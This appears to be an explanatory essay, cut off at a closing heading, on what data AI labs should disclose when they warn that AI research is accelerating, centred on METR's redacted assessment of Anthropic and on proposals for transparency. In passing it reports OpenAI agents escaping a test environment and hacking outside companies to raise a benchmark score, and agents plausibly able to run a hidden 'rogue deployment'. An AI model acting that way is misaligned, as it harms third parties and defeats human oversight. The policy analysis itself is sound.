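# What data AI labs should publish when they warn that AI progress is accelerating

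## What the labs claim and what each claim implies

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In 2026 the heads of several labs, and many of their staff, warned that AI is speeding up the research that produces new AI, and that this could end in catastrophe. The labs hold most of the evidence that would support or weaken the warning, such as test scores of unreleased models, computing budgets, and records of how much of this research AI does. People disagree about what a lab should disclose when it gives such a warning, and to whom.

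On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, published the results of an investigation at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, at least on well-defined tasks. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR writes in the opening notice of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed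 up other developers.

METR was free to share its top-level conclusions, but readers have only a partial account of the evidence behind them. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else who read it might have reached different conclusions.

The pace of progress at a lab is how fast the measured capability of its models rises. A headline multiple of that pace, such as "twice", means nothing unless readers know which earlier period it is compared with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives it only as "a year ago".

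### How a lab builds a model, and where AI does part of the work

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts until the model performs well. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages use huge amounts of computing power, or compute. A full training run costs too much to repeat casually, so staff first try out ideas in many smaller experiments. After the full run, they test the model and decide whether to release it.

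Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Until about 2023, people at Anthropic did all of this by hand. Then they began to paste in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs on their own. Agents now work for hours at a stretch and delegate to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

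AI has taken over less of the research work. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents designed every experiment in a study of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Humans still do most of the work of choosing which problems matter and judging which results to trust.

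Outsiders cannot try some of the models that do this work. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that made it, before or without a public release. Anthropic's chart of its code output marks the date when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the date of its release. The nonprofit METR had to get access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a set of risk findings described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Anyone can test a released model, but if the best models stay internal for months, public tests give a late and incomplete picture of how fast a lab is moving. Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened, and that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

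The furthest point this trend could reach is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. They sketch three futures. The trend might stall, because research judgment turns out not to improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. Labs might keep getting more efficient while people set the direction and judge the results. Or AI might take over the whole process, in which case the supply of compute would largely set the pace. They consider a stall unlikely and think their evidence points toward the second future. So the lab that did most to put recursive self-improvement in the news was presenting evidence of heavy AI assistance, not of recursive self-improvement.

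### Four claims inside one warning

A typical warning about accelerating AI makes four claims that are easy to conflate: AI does more of a lab's work, the lab's researchers get more done, its models improve faster as a result, and catastrophe is therefore closer. Each later claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

The share of code that Claude writes does not measure researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's effective output. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still derives an uplift of more than two from Anthropic's code figures, on the assumption that a line of code is worth what it used to be. Others at METR disagree. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. Favaro and Clark mention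 exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, which are useful but presumably worth less than whatever people were already doing first. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported, by their own estimates, a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

Suppose that researchers really do get much more done. Their lab's models may still not improve at anything like the same multiple, because some parts of the process do not speed up. Computer scientists call the relevant rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

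1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Imagine that half the time needed to improve a model goes on researchers' own work and the other half on waiting for training runs. If the researchers become four times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.6. Infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. The even split here is made up for the sake of the arithmetic, and in practice it would shift, since faster researchers might find ways to need fewer training runs. Still, the real split matters a great deal, and a lab is far better placed than an outsider to know it. Anthropic has already run into one such limit: people could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

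To claim that progress is accelerating because of AI is also to make a claim about cause. Models can improve faster without AI doing research, since a lab may have bought more compute, hired more people or had a lucky year. The AI contribution is the part of a change in pace that comes from using AI in research, and measuring it requires separating out everything else. Revenue growth alone makes this hard, because more revenue pays for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. A lab's models could therefore improve steeply over the same months that its use of AI rose steeply, without one causing the other. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration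 to AI.

Inferring catastrophe from faster progress requires the most additional assumptions. The usual argument is that if models improve faster than people can learn to secure, monitor and correct them, flaws that are rare today may go unfixed. Favaro and Clark worry that such flaws could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. But they also allow that capable and well-behaved models might find safety solutions that humans have missed. Which of these happens depends on how the models behave, what safeguards surround them and how much authority a lab gives them, and a graph of rising benchmark scores doesn't show any of these. A measured speed-up also doesn't establish whether the feedback from AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on that question in a July note for METR.

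METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports treat speed and danger as separate matters. A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, the level of capability or acceleration at which the lab's own policy calls for stronger precautions. These judgments are compatible, so a claim that progress is accelerating should not be read as a claim that current models are dangerous.

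AI can also be dangerous when progress isn't accelerating. METR's progress report describes AI agents inside the labs that plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That finding doesn't depend on whether progress sped up. Labs also need as much evidence to say that risk is low as to say that it is high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

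### The warnings of 2026

OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 blog post that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

*When AI builds itself* followed on June 4, 2026, with internal figures on code and productivity. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and said they expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to check on one another and an agreed party to rule on disputes. They argued that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change which lab was ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive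 self-improvement*, noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, and quoted critics who doubted that the call was sincere.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. On July 28, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 within a day or so. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,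 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

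Amodei went further in mid-September, demanding a slowdown rather than presenting it as an option: "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first of his two reasons was how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer. This is a claim about the pace of progress, so a lab's internal data could help confirm or refute it. Amodei also set out a three-part plan for regulating the industry, to which Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing makes the risks worse but asked why the company winning the race should help write its rules.

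*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November sequel, is the most specific of the four documents. In it, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Governments would gain the power to block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, although Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

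In six months, the requests grew from keeping an option open to giving governments a veto over training runs. There are four main views on who should see the evidence behind such a large request. Some people think a lab that warns the public should publish its evidence so that anyone can check it. Others think labs should show their confidential data to outside evaluators, who would then report their conclusions. A third group wants governments to compel disclosure. The journalist Kelsey Piper, for example, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea that Mowshowitz has endorsed. Skeptics think a warning from a company with investors to impress should be given less weight until the company provides data.

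## The view that the evidence behind a warning should be public

If a lab says that its own progress is becoming dangerous, the obvious demand is for it to publish what it knows. Ajeya Cotra made a careful case for something close to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The essay is about loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose control of the AI systems they have built. It only touches on the pace of progress, but most of its argument also applies to warnings about acceleration.

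### Cotra's argument

By September, many people in AI policy wanted outside evaluators to verify labs' promises to slow down, or to audit whether labs followed their own safety policies. Cotra sees value in both but thinks it is too early for either. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but for loss of control there is no agreed standard, and labs make few claims precise enough to compare with one.

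Researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but a high score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Nobody can confidently say how large the risk will be even a few months ahead, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce far more dangerous systems.

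The labs' statements don't make up for this. Cotra finds them too general to verify or disprove, and no lab's public claims cover all the important questions. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not supported its claim of very low risk, but that finding did not come close to showing whether the claim was true.

Cotra also assumes that caution by individual labs won't be enough, and that keeping the risk acceptable will probably take industry-wide technical standards, including international ones. People can't negotiate such standards without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what each lab does about it and how well that works. An evaluator who visits a lab and reports only a verdict adds little to that understanding. So Cotra thinks the field needs to produce far more evidence before it can do much auditing, and that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the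 evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra calls this evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust evaluators to report truthfully what they saw, but could judge for themselves what it means.

Labs would get some of the benefit. Sharing safety methods privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, so researchers mostly learn what other labs do from public papers and reports, which rarely give enough detail to copy the methods. Scientists outside the industry would gain more. A catastrophe would harm them as it would everyone else, but they profit much less from speed than lab employees do, and Cotra expects that standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently. Published evidence would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who is careless or too friendly with the lab that gave them access.

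The complaint about vagueness applies less to a warning about acceleration, because "twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025" is a number that someone with the data could recompute. The complaint about immature science still applies in full. Even METR's staff disagree about what some of Anthropic's figures mean, and readers have the most to gain from seeing the evidence themselves in cases like that.

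The November assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard. Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's August report on the Hugging Face breach was "about as good as mine", even though METR had withheld its prompts and code. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could interpret the November findings as well as the people inside.

### How much companies publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best general measure of openness in the industry. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score AI companies on 100 indicators, from training data to economic impact. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind these companies sell.) In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

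That fall overstates the change in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators for the first time, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would be between 48 and 50, so they account for roughly half the drop. Two returning companies, IBM and Writer, became much more open.

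Still, some of the decline is hard to explain away. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves, though it ranked second of the six companies that have appeared in every edition. Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

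The Index covers flagship products, so it is only indirect evidence about what labs disclose of their internal research. Its finding on training compute is directly relevant to acceleration, because outsiders would need compute figures to estimate the AI contribution. Stanford HAI lists training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. The researchers also found that openness depends mostly on what each company chooses to do. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and is the only company that discloses enough for outsiders to replicate its training data. But IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model, and the labs that are racing have more to lose from disclosure.

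### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a far more radical plan, *AI 2040*. It centers on an arms-control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI development. Under what the group calls total research transparency, almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs would become public immediately. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra summarizes the idea as letting anyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run.

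The group starts with requirements for any transparency scheme. The two governments must be able to verify the deal without trusting each other, so both need to see what the big computing clusters are doing. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, must be safe from theft, even by a hostile state. The public must keep access to the best models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading a description of it. The group then compares four options.

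| Option | What outsiders would see | Share of algorithmic progress the group expects to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, experiments and training runs | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports, partly redacted, that both governments approve; auditors on site see much more | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay inside the secure site | About 14% |
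| Shutdown | No large-scale research takes place | Not applicable |

The leak figures are very rough guesses, and the group would like security experts to improve them. If they are anywhere near right, partial secrecy protects less than one might expect. Filtered transparency would already leak nearly half of algorithmic progress, because researchers who leave the site take ideas with them.

METR's work at Anthropic was a small-scale version of filtered transparency. An auditor went inside, and a redacted report came out. The group notes that filtered transparency with maximal redaction is close to algorithmic security, and the November assessment had moved partway toward that. The one large difference is that under the plan both governments would have to approve what leaves the site, whereas Anthropic controlled the redactions to a report about itself.

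The group would move frontier research into special datacenters with separate databases, to make total transparency compatible with secure weights. One database would hold the weights, some of the training data and some settings, and no human could look inside it. Another would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request an item from the second database, and a copy of whatever left the site would go into a public archive. A cap on outgoing data of about one megabyte per second would help protect the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is about a terabyte, which would take up the whole channel for more than eleven days at that rate. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the datacenters and run experiments on half-trained models.

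The group wants the evidence made public mainly because it expects this to lead to better decisions. Regulators would have to judge which capabilities are too dangerous to build and which algorithms to ban. If the evidence stays inside the labs, the only well-informed experts regulators can consult work for the companies being regulated. Showing it to rival labs would help, since competitors are happy to point out one another's recklessness, but all of them would be biased against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence is public, anyone can write a risk analysis or check one for mistakes.

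The second reason is that secrecy makes power easier to abuse. A company or government could covertly train a widely used model to serve its own interests, and a public record of training would give others evidence to investigate. The same record would help courts and voters tell whether a regulator was punishing a company unfairly or doing its job.

Another argument for disclosure is that it could remove a reason to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in plain language because this makes misbehavior easier to catch. But each lab has a motive to explore unreadable designs in case a rival does so first and gains an edge. If every lab could see every other lab's work, none could gain a lasting edge that way, and each could leave such designs alone. This only works if every lab discloses. A lab that was the only one to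 publish its methods would help its rivals without ending the race, so *AI 2040* is more useful for deciding what a treaty should require than for deciding what Anthropic should have published in November.

### Internal model transparency

A more modest proposal, internal model transparency, targets the same incentive without an international treaty. Once a lab deploys a model internally, it would also have to let researchers at other labs use it. The lab could keep its algorithms and data secret.

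The proposal assumes that labs race to automate research because skill at AI research gives a lab an advantage in every other field, so no lab can risk falling behind in it. Suppose that Google DeepMind has the best model for science and Anthropic the best for coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to speed up its own research and build a science model that beats DeepMind's. But if DeepMind's researchers can use the same coding model as soon as Anthropic's staff can, Anthropic loses that advantage. DeepMind might even end up ahead, because it could combine Anthropic's model with scientific data that Anthropic lacks. Labs would then have a reason to spend less on automating research and more on whatever their competitors can't use.

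Enforcement looks fairly simple, because an inspector would only have to check that outsiders can use the same model as insiders. A lab could still cheat by serving a weakened version or charging an absurd price, and the proposal's author leaves those problems open. The author also admits that the rule would probably speed up progress at first, by letting trailing labs compete again, and that labs would keep building strong coding models because customers pay for them.

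The rule would let researchers at competing labs test a lab's best internal model immediately instead of waiting for its release. Evaluators such as METR could do the same if the rule covered them, as the author suggests it might. With that access, other labs' safety teams might have noticed the flaws in the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had deployed only internally. Outsiders could also measure the pace of progress much better, but they still wouldn't know its cause, because access to a model doesn't reveal how much compute went into it or how much of the research AI did.

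### What outsiders made of OpenAI's figures

One objection to publication is that outsiders couldn't make sense of the data. This could be tested after November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well its models do in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the data would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considered shared safety measures too urgent to withhold it for that reason.

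The measure is perplexity. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the tokens that really came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

and a lower figure means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's test text was its own internal source code, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports.

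Within about a week, people outside OpenAI had drawn conclusions from the figures and begun to dispute them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from the stages after pretraining. The score then improved hugely by GPT-6.2, and there was a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Mowshowitz took this as another reason to think progress is accelerating.

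The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. If the figures don't correct for that change, scores from before and after it aren't comparable. Acceleration appears as a flat stretch followed by a steep one, so a measurement artifact with that shape could be mistaken for it.

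Another criticism was that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would flatter them. Eight days after OpenAI's post, Vladimir Ivanov was able to examine this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which measured the perplexity of 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The choice of text made little difference to the main result, which was that perplexity missed about half of the progress. Models with equal perplexity still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, while the best open models gained 13.3.

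I'd be too generous to call the matter settled.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original test because the source code is private. But a few published numbers let outsiders test one serious objection within days and identify others that only OpenAI can answer.

Cotra reports a similar experience from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May. For months only a small group at METR could see all the material. Once the redactions were done and the group could talk to more of its peers, Cotra writes, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. Publication lets some people extract facts from a lab and others interpret them. Being good at the first task doesn't make someone good at the second, a distinction that *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* also draws.

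### Selective release

A harder problem is that labs decide what to publish. OpenAI picked the metric, the test text and the date. Nothing suggests that it picked them to mislead, but a lab could choose a curve that made its progress look alarmingly fast or reassuringly slow. The nonprofit Redwood Research has a related worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Its *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a public report that compiles the evidence about the level of risk, because publishing safety cases alone would have bad effects on what people believe. A lab that publishes only the evidence for acceleration could distort people's beliefs in the opposite direction.

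Mowshowitz proposes asking every lab for the same figures. They needn't be comparable between labs at first, since changes from one model to the next within a lab are already informative, and a lab that thinks perplexity is a poor metric should explain why. This limits a lab's ability to choose which figures to publish, but outsiders would still be asking only for data they already know exist.

Cotra's July essay describes this difficulty in METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to share bore on the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask labs about dangers it had already thought of, but it couldn't ask them to describe their training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without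 the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Total research transparency would solve the problem, because outsiders wouldn't need to know beforehand what to ask for.

The AI Futures Project concedes that labs might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehavior, if they could never hide the results. The published record would then be complete, but labs would have run fewer of the most important experiments.

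Shared evidence also doesn't settle what to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses a scene in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn on the job and the world argues over whether to allow it. Everyone can see the research, but the plan has no procedure for resolving the dispute. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement built on open research would improve on the present one. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group addresses the charge that a small elite would decide which research to permit. It says the evidence behind any ban would be open to scrutiny. That is a fair reply about accountability, but it doesn't answer the critique about procedure.

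Cotra doesn't expect total transparency soon and calls it "a very tall order". It would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside audits, in which labs will keep asking evaluators to leave things out.

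## The labs' reasons for withholding data

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information could help malicious actors and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The update came out in mid-October, three weeks before METR published its assessment, and announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" to the company. Evaluators would see the sensitive material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

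After the assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, also argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the X post in which McCandlish said this, which the Associated Press reported. In the same post, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

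### Security, profit and the race

Even strong advocates of openness would keep some things secret, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* does with model weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) likewise says that labs need not share everything, because transparency sometimes trades off against security. Someone who steals the weights has the model, and knowing exactly how its safeguards fail makes it possible to misuse it. But security explains little of the dispute over data on AI progress, because knowing that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before would not help anyone steal one.

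The commercial reason applies to more of the data. Compute is one of a lab's largest costs. A competitor who knew how Anthropic divided its compute between training, experiments and paying customers could estimate what its products cost to run and how large its next model might be. Labs do guard against each other. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its programming interface in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The commercial motive is legitimate, but a company that wants governments to be able to block training runs can hardly expect them to put its profits ahead of their need for evidence.

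McCandlish's point about speed is stronger because it follows from the warning itself. If fast progress is dangerous and several labs are racing, anything that helps the others go faster adds to the danger. Anthropic, for example, announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next pretraining run. A company can delay a run more easily if it has a lead. If Anthropic's publications save a competitor six weeks of failed experiments, the delay may do nothing but put a different lab in front.

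This argument gets stronger as a lab gets closer to automating its own research. A lab that has found nothing unusual would lose little by publishing almost everything. But if recursive self-improvement would give a lab an advantage in every field, as the proposal for internal model transparency assumes, a working method for it would be about the most valuable secret a lab could leak. The same advantage would also increase the public's need for evidence from that lab.

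But McCandlish's argument is only about what competitors might learn, so it isn't a reason to keep data from an official or an academic who doesn't build models, unless that person is likely to leak it. Secrecy also works less well against competitors than against the public, because a rival lab can hire researchers who know what was redacted.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a lab made a particular redaction for safety or for profit, since both are often reasons to hide the same thing. A lab could reduce suspicion by giving its reason for each redaction, at least in general terms. But METR notes that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they protect.

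### What each kind of data would give away

An aggregate pace figure, such as METR's "about twice", reveals the least to competitors. They can infer from it that something at Anthropic is working, but not what. They can also learn much of this later by testing Anthropic's released models. If Anthropic had kept the figure secret, the public would have had little more than the company's own description of its progress.

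Other labs have also published aggregates. Google DeepMind has released figures on its own progress, and OpenAI published its perplexity curve while conceding that competitors would see where it stood. These companies have strong reasons to guard against rivals, so their choices suggest that they expected the harm to be tolerable, but don't show how much competitors gained. A documented case of a rival using a published aggregate to speed up its research would support secrecy much better than the general claim that this could happen.

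An unreleased model's scores reveal more, because they show how far ahead a lab is and on what kinds of task. A competitor could respond by rushing out a release or moving staff to an area where it is behind. A single composite score would hide most of that detail. Scores also become less sensitive once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. But if a lab waits until release to publish scores, the models it never releases leave a permanent gap in the public record.

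The date on which most employees got access to a model is useful because, as Brinsa explains, it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Suppose that staff get one model in January and another, 8 points better on a capability index, in July. The lab's models are improving at 16 points a year. If the lab releases the first model in February but holds the second until December, outsiders see the same 8 points spread over ten months, or 9.6 points a year. They would underestimate the pace by 40% because the lab waited longer before the second release. Publishing a date and a composite score for each model would correct the error and reveal nothing about how the lab built either one.

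Anthropic specifically mentions compute as sensitive, but without figures on compute and staff, the public can't separate AI's contribution from ordinary growth. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR said it could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration, but readers have to take this on trust. Staff figures matter too, because one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

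To assess a warning that AI progress is accelerating, outsiders mostly need growth rates. If Anthropic said that its training compute had grown by the same factor this year as last year, readers could rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that compute had grown faster, without learning how many chips the company has. Anthropic could also publish the growth rate of its research staff. Competitors would still learn something about its strategy, but much less than from a budget.

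Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, usually measured by how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same result. One simple way to combine the two is

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab's compute and efficiency each used to triple every year, so that its effective compute grew ninefold, and that each ninefold increase raises a model's score by the same amount. To improve twice as fast, the lab would need its effective compute to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year. If its compute still only tripled, its efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. The lab's estimate of its algorithmic progress is therefore a good check on its pace figure. If it measured only a fivefold gain in efficiency, then the pace figure, the efficiency estimate or the assumption that connects them would be wrong.

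A competitor would learn from the total gain that much more efficient methods exist, which is useful information. Publishing the breakdown by technique is far more dangerous, because it would come close to showing competitors what to try next. A lab could publish the total with an error range and show the breakdown only to evaluators.

The case for secrecy is strongest for analyses of the bottlenecks that limit a lab's speed, which might be chips, data or the judgment of senior researchers. A full account of what slows Anthropic down, and of how its staff got around earlier obstacles, could save a competitor months of trial and error. But the public also badly needs this information, because governments have more time to prepare if progress is about to hit a limit than if it can keep accelerating.

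METR was able to report that it found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This is one of its most worrying findings, and Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted material about it. Evaluators could instead list the possible limits they examined and their confidence about each, without revealing how the lab overcame them. Readers could then at least notice if the evaluators had missed one.

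### How disclosure could backfire

A lab that has to publish whatever it knows about its own acceleration has a reason to collect less data. It would still track its compute and test scores, because it can't train models without tracking them. But it can build the next model without estimating the AI contribution, and a careful study of researcher uplift takes staff time away from other work. The lab could easily rely instead on evidence too imprecise for anyone to hold it accountable.

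Some of the existing evidence is already loose. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold on average in October. METR gave the polls little weight.

Publication might also make labs less frank. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Chan and Huamani report that METR, which had access to both versions, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

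Confidentiality doesn't justify Anthropic's decision to leave out of the public version that the estimate was just below two and might be too low, though Anthropic may have been candid in the private version because it was private. A competitor could do nothing with that information, but it would have changed how the public read the report.

A disclosure rule can reduce the incentive not to measure by specifying what a lab must measure and when. A lab then can't comply by not measuring, although it could still measure badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposes quarterly reports to the federal government on how far labs have automated their research, with an extra report after any material change. A regular schedule is also better than a deadline tied to each model release, because staff are already rushing to finish at that point and models kept for internal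 use would never trigger the deadline.

Another worry is that news of acceleration could intensify the race between labs. A lab that hears its rival has doubled its pace may put more money into automating research and feel less able to stop for safety work. This is plausible, and credible evidence could make the effect stronger, because a finding by METR is harder for competitors to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's claim.

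By the time a lab is deciding whether to publish its evidence, it has usually already announced that progress is accelerating. Amodei did so in September, and people felt the pressure in November without seeing the redacted parts of METR's report. Mowshowitz says that even the redacted report moved many people toward expecting powerful AI sooner. So the worry is mainly a reason to be careful about issuing warnings at all. After a warning, more detail could even calm people down. METR noted, for example, that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

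If a lab such as Anthropic wants legislators to believe its warning and act on it, it also has to accept that competing labs will believe it.

### Publishing part of the evidence

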